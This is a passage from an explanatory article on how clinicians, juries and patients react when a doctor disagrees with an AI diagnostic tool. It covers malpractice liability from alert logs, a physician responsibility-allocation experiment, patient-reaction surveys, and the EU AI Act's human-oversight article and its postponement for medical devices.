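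The 2026 result is good news for clinician-first displays. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but an independent first reading reduced the share siding with the patient by 22 percentage points, to about the level found without AI in the earlier experiment. The 2026 experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from the independent reading or from reading twice, because no version had two readings with AI.

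Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older survey in which legal researchers gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four situations, where an AI recommended standard or nonstandard care and the doctor accepted or rejected it. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

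### When the log becomes evidence

A display that contradicts the clinician produces the kind of facts these participants read. The software needs the clinician's first answer and the AI's answer to work, and it will often store both, along with the time of the alert and the clinician's response. A patient's lawyer could then argue that a radiologist who missed a bleed had received a specific warning and chose to reject it, whereas without the display the miss would look like an oversight.

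Bettelheim reports that there are few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability, so it is uncertain how courts will treat these logs. The logs could also help the clinician, for example by showing that a radiologist read the scan independently, reopened it after the alert and recorded a reason for keeping the original answer. A hospital that had measured how often its alerts were right could show the jury that figure too. In PRAIM, fewer than one in ten alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, which makes rejecting an alert look less reckless.

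A clinician worried about lawsuits can avoid a damaging log by accepting every alert. In the invented breast-screening example, that would send about 23 healthy women for further tests for every woman with cancer. The healthy women would go through the tests and the anxiety, but few would have grounds to sue. Grayson Baird, who worked on both jury experiments, told Penn State that a disagreement that proves wrong "will be used against you", and that patients and the health system pay for the resulting caution. Bernstein shares this concern about defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves.

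An extra test after a disagreement is not always defensive. The intensive-care clinicians who wanted an ultrasound scan before deciding about fluids would have changed the treatment based on the result. But a clinician who expects a test to add nothing, and orders it because the log would look bad without it, is still deferring to the AI and adding the expense of a test. Neither the jury experiments nor the Axios report measured how often clinicians do this.

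In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The shield, as Bettelheim describes it, might not cover the radiologist in the jury experiments, because the AI had worked correctly. The disclosure rule could help more, since participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. Bettelheim also quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that this puts too much responsibility on the person who appears to control the technology.

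### Does assigning responsibility change the diagnosis?

The way a hospital divides responsibility might also affect how carefully doctors think. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 96 licensed physicians, 24 in each of four groups. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination. For each case, they gave a diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their own if the two differed.

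One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. In the "dynamic" group, cues about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received none of this information.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
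| Control | 59% | 0.15 |
| Full | 60% | 0.19 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 72% | 0.04 |

Making physicians fully responsible did not improve their diagnoses. The dynamic arrangement raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians with equal responsibility were less accurate, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but their confidence was clearly a worse guide to whether they were right.

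Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility equally may leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The dynamic cues also appeared at the moment of conflict, so they may have worked as a cognitive forcing function. Any prompt to check again might have worked equally well, whatever its message about responsibility.

Oddly, the equal group ended with 50% accuracy and the dynamic group with 72%, although physicians in both groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the control group. Frequent revision should not lower accuracy unless much of the advice was wrong or physicians changed to diagnoses that the AI had not suggested. Each group was small and no real patient or lawsuit was at stake, so the experiment is a poor basis for assigning legal liability, though it is a good reason to test prompts at the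 point of disagreement.

### How patients react

Patients may also push doctors towards more testing. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to check for lung cancer. Some received a result from a radiologist alone, and others from a radiologist and an AI that agreed. In the other two groups, the radiologist and the AI disagreed. One measured a nodule at 7 mm, put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and recommended another scan in six months, while the other measured it at 9 mm, put the risk at 5–15% and recommended more imaging immediately.

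On average, participants judged the radiologist more harshly only for recommending less testing than the AI, not for recommending more. When the radiologist recommended less, participants' agreement with the radiologist averaged 4.0 on a six-point scale, compared with about 4.6 in each of the other groups. In this group, 48% would have followed the advice to wait, compared with 63% when a radiologist alone gave the same advice. Participants were also less willing to recommend the radiologist who wanted less testing than the AI to friends and family.

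Participants' preferences about medical care explained part of this. The 40% who generally want everything possible done especially disliked the radiologist who recommended less than the AI. The 19% who prefer to avoid unnecessary care objected to the radiologist who recommended more, but did not give extra credit to the one who recommended less. Nobody in the study knew which reader was right, so the reactions don't show who deserved more trust. Together with the jury experiments, they suggest that a radiologist who overrules an AI's warning risks disapproval at the time and blame later.

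A smaller experiment found that being contradicted by an AI can damage a doctor's image even when no scan is involved. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes how researchers offered 135 US adults an online therapy session with "Dr Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed.

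Participants found the recommendation more credible when the chatbot, Dr Alex, agreed with the doctor. When the two disagreed, participants saw more medical uncertainty and considered the doctor lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr Alex human-like, and the effect on uncertainty was especially strong among those who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than people. A chatbot's advice about everyday stress is very different from a suspected tumour, so the result may not apply to a real doctor whom the patient already knows.

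The researchers also suggested what doctors could say to patients. Cheng Chen suggested that a doctor could mention that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring together, without calling it a disagreement. S. Shyam Sundar suggested pointing out the disagreement and explaining its likely cause, such as an AI trained mostly on data from patients unlike this one. Sundar's approach fits better with the openness Pozzi and colleagues ask for, provided the doctor has grounds for the explanation and isn't just defending the original plan.

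### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human oversight. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, among other things. They must also be able to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, a provision that Pozzi and colleagues quote.

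A display that lets the clinician keep the original answer formally provides the power to override the AI. An AI hard stop with no way around it would be difficult to reconcile with Article 14. But the article does not determine when a clinician should override the AI or who is liable afterwards, and a clinician who expects a jury to punish a wrong override may hesitate to make one. Awareness of automation bias is also only a modest safeguard. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed advice did harm even though the physicians had learned to question AI output. The article's clause on automation bias does not cover under-reliance, the opposite failure, which was more common in the pooled experiments and in Penda's trial.

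These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the European Union's AI Act on 8 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, it postpones the sections containing the high-risk duties, including the one with Article 14. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which the law firm Freshfields says include medical devices.

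The delay occurred partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Only one standard had appeared by then. The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, notes that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the EU's medical-device regulations the primary framework for AI in these devices.
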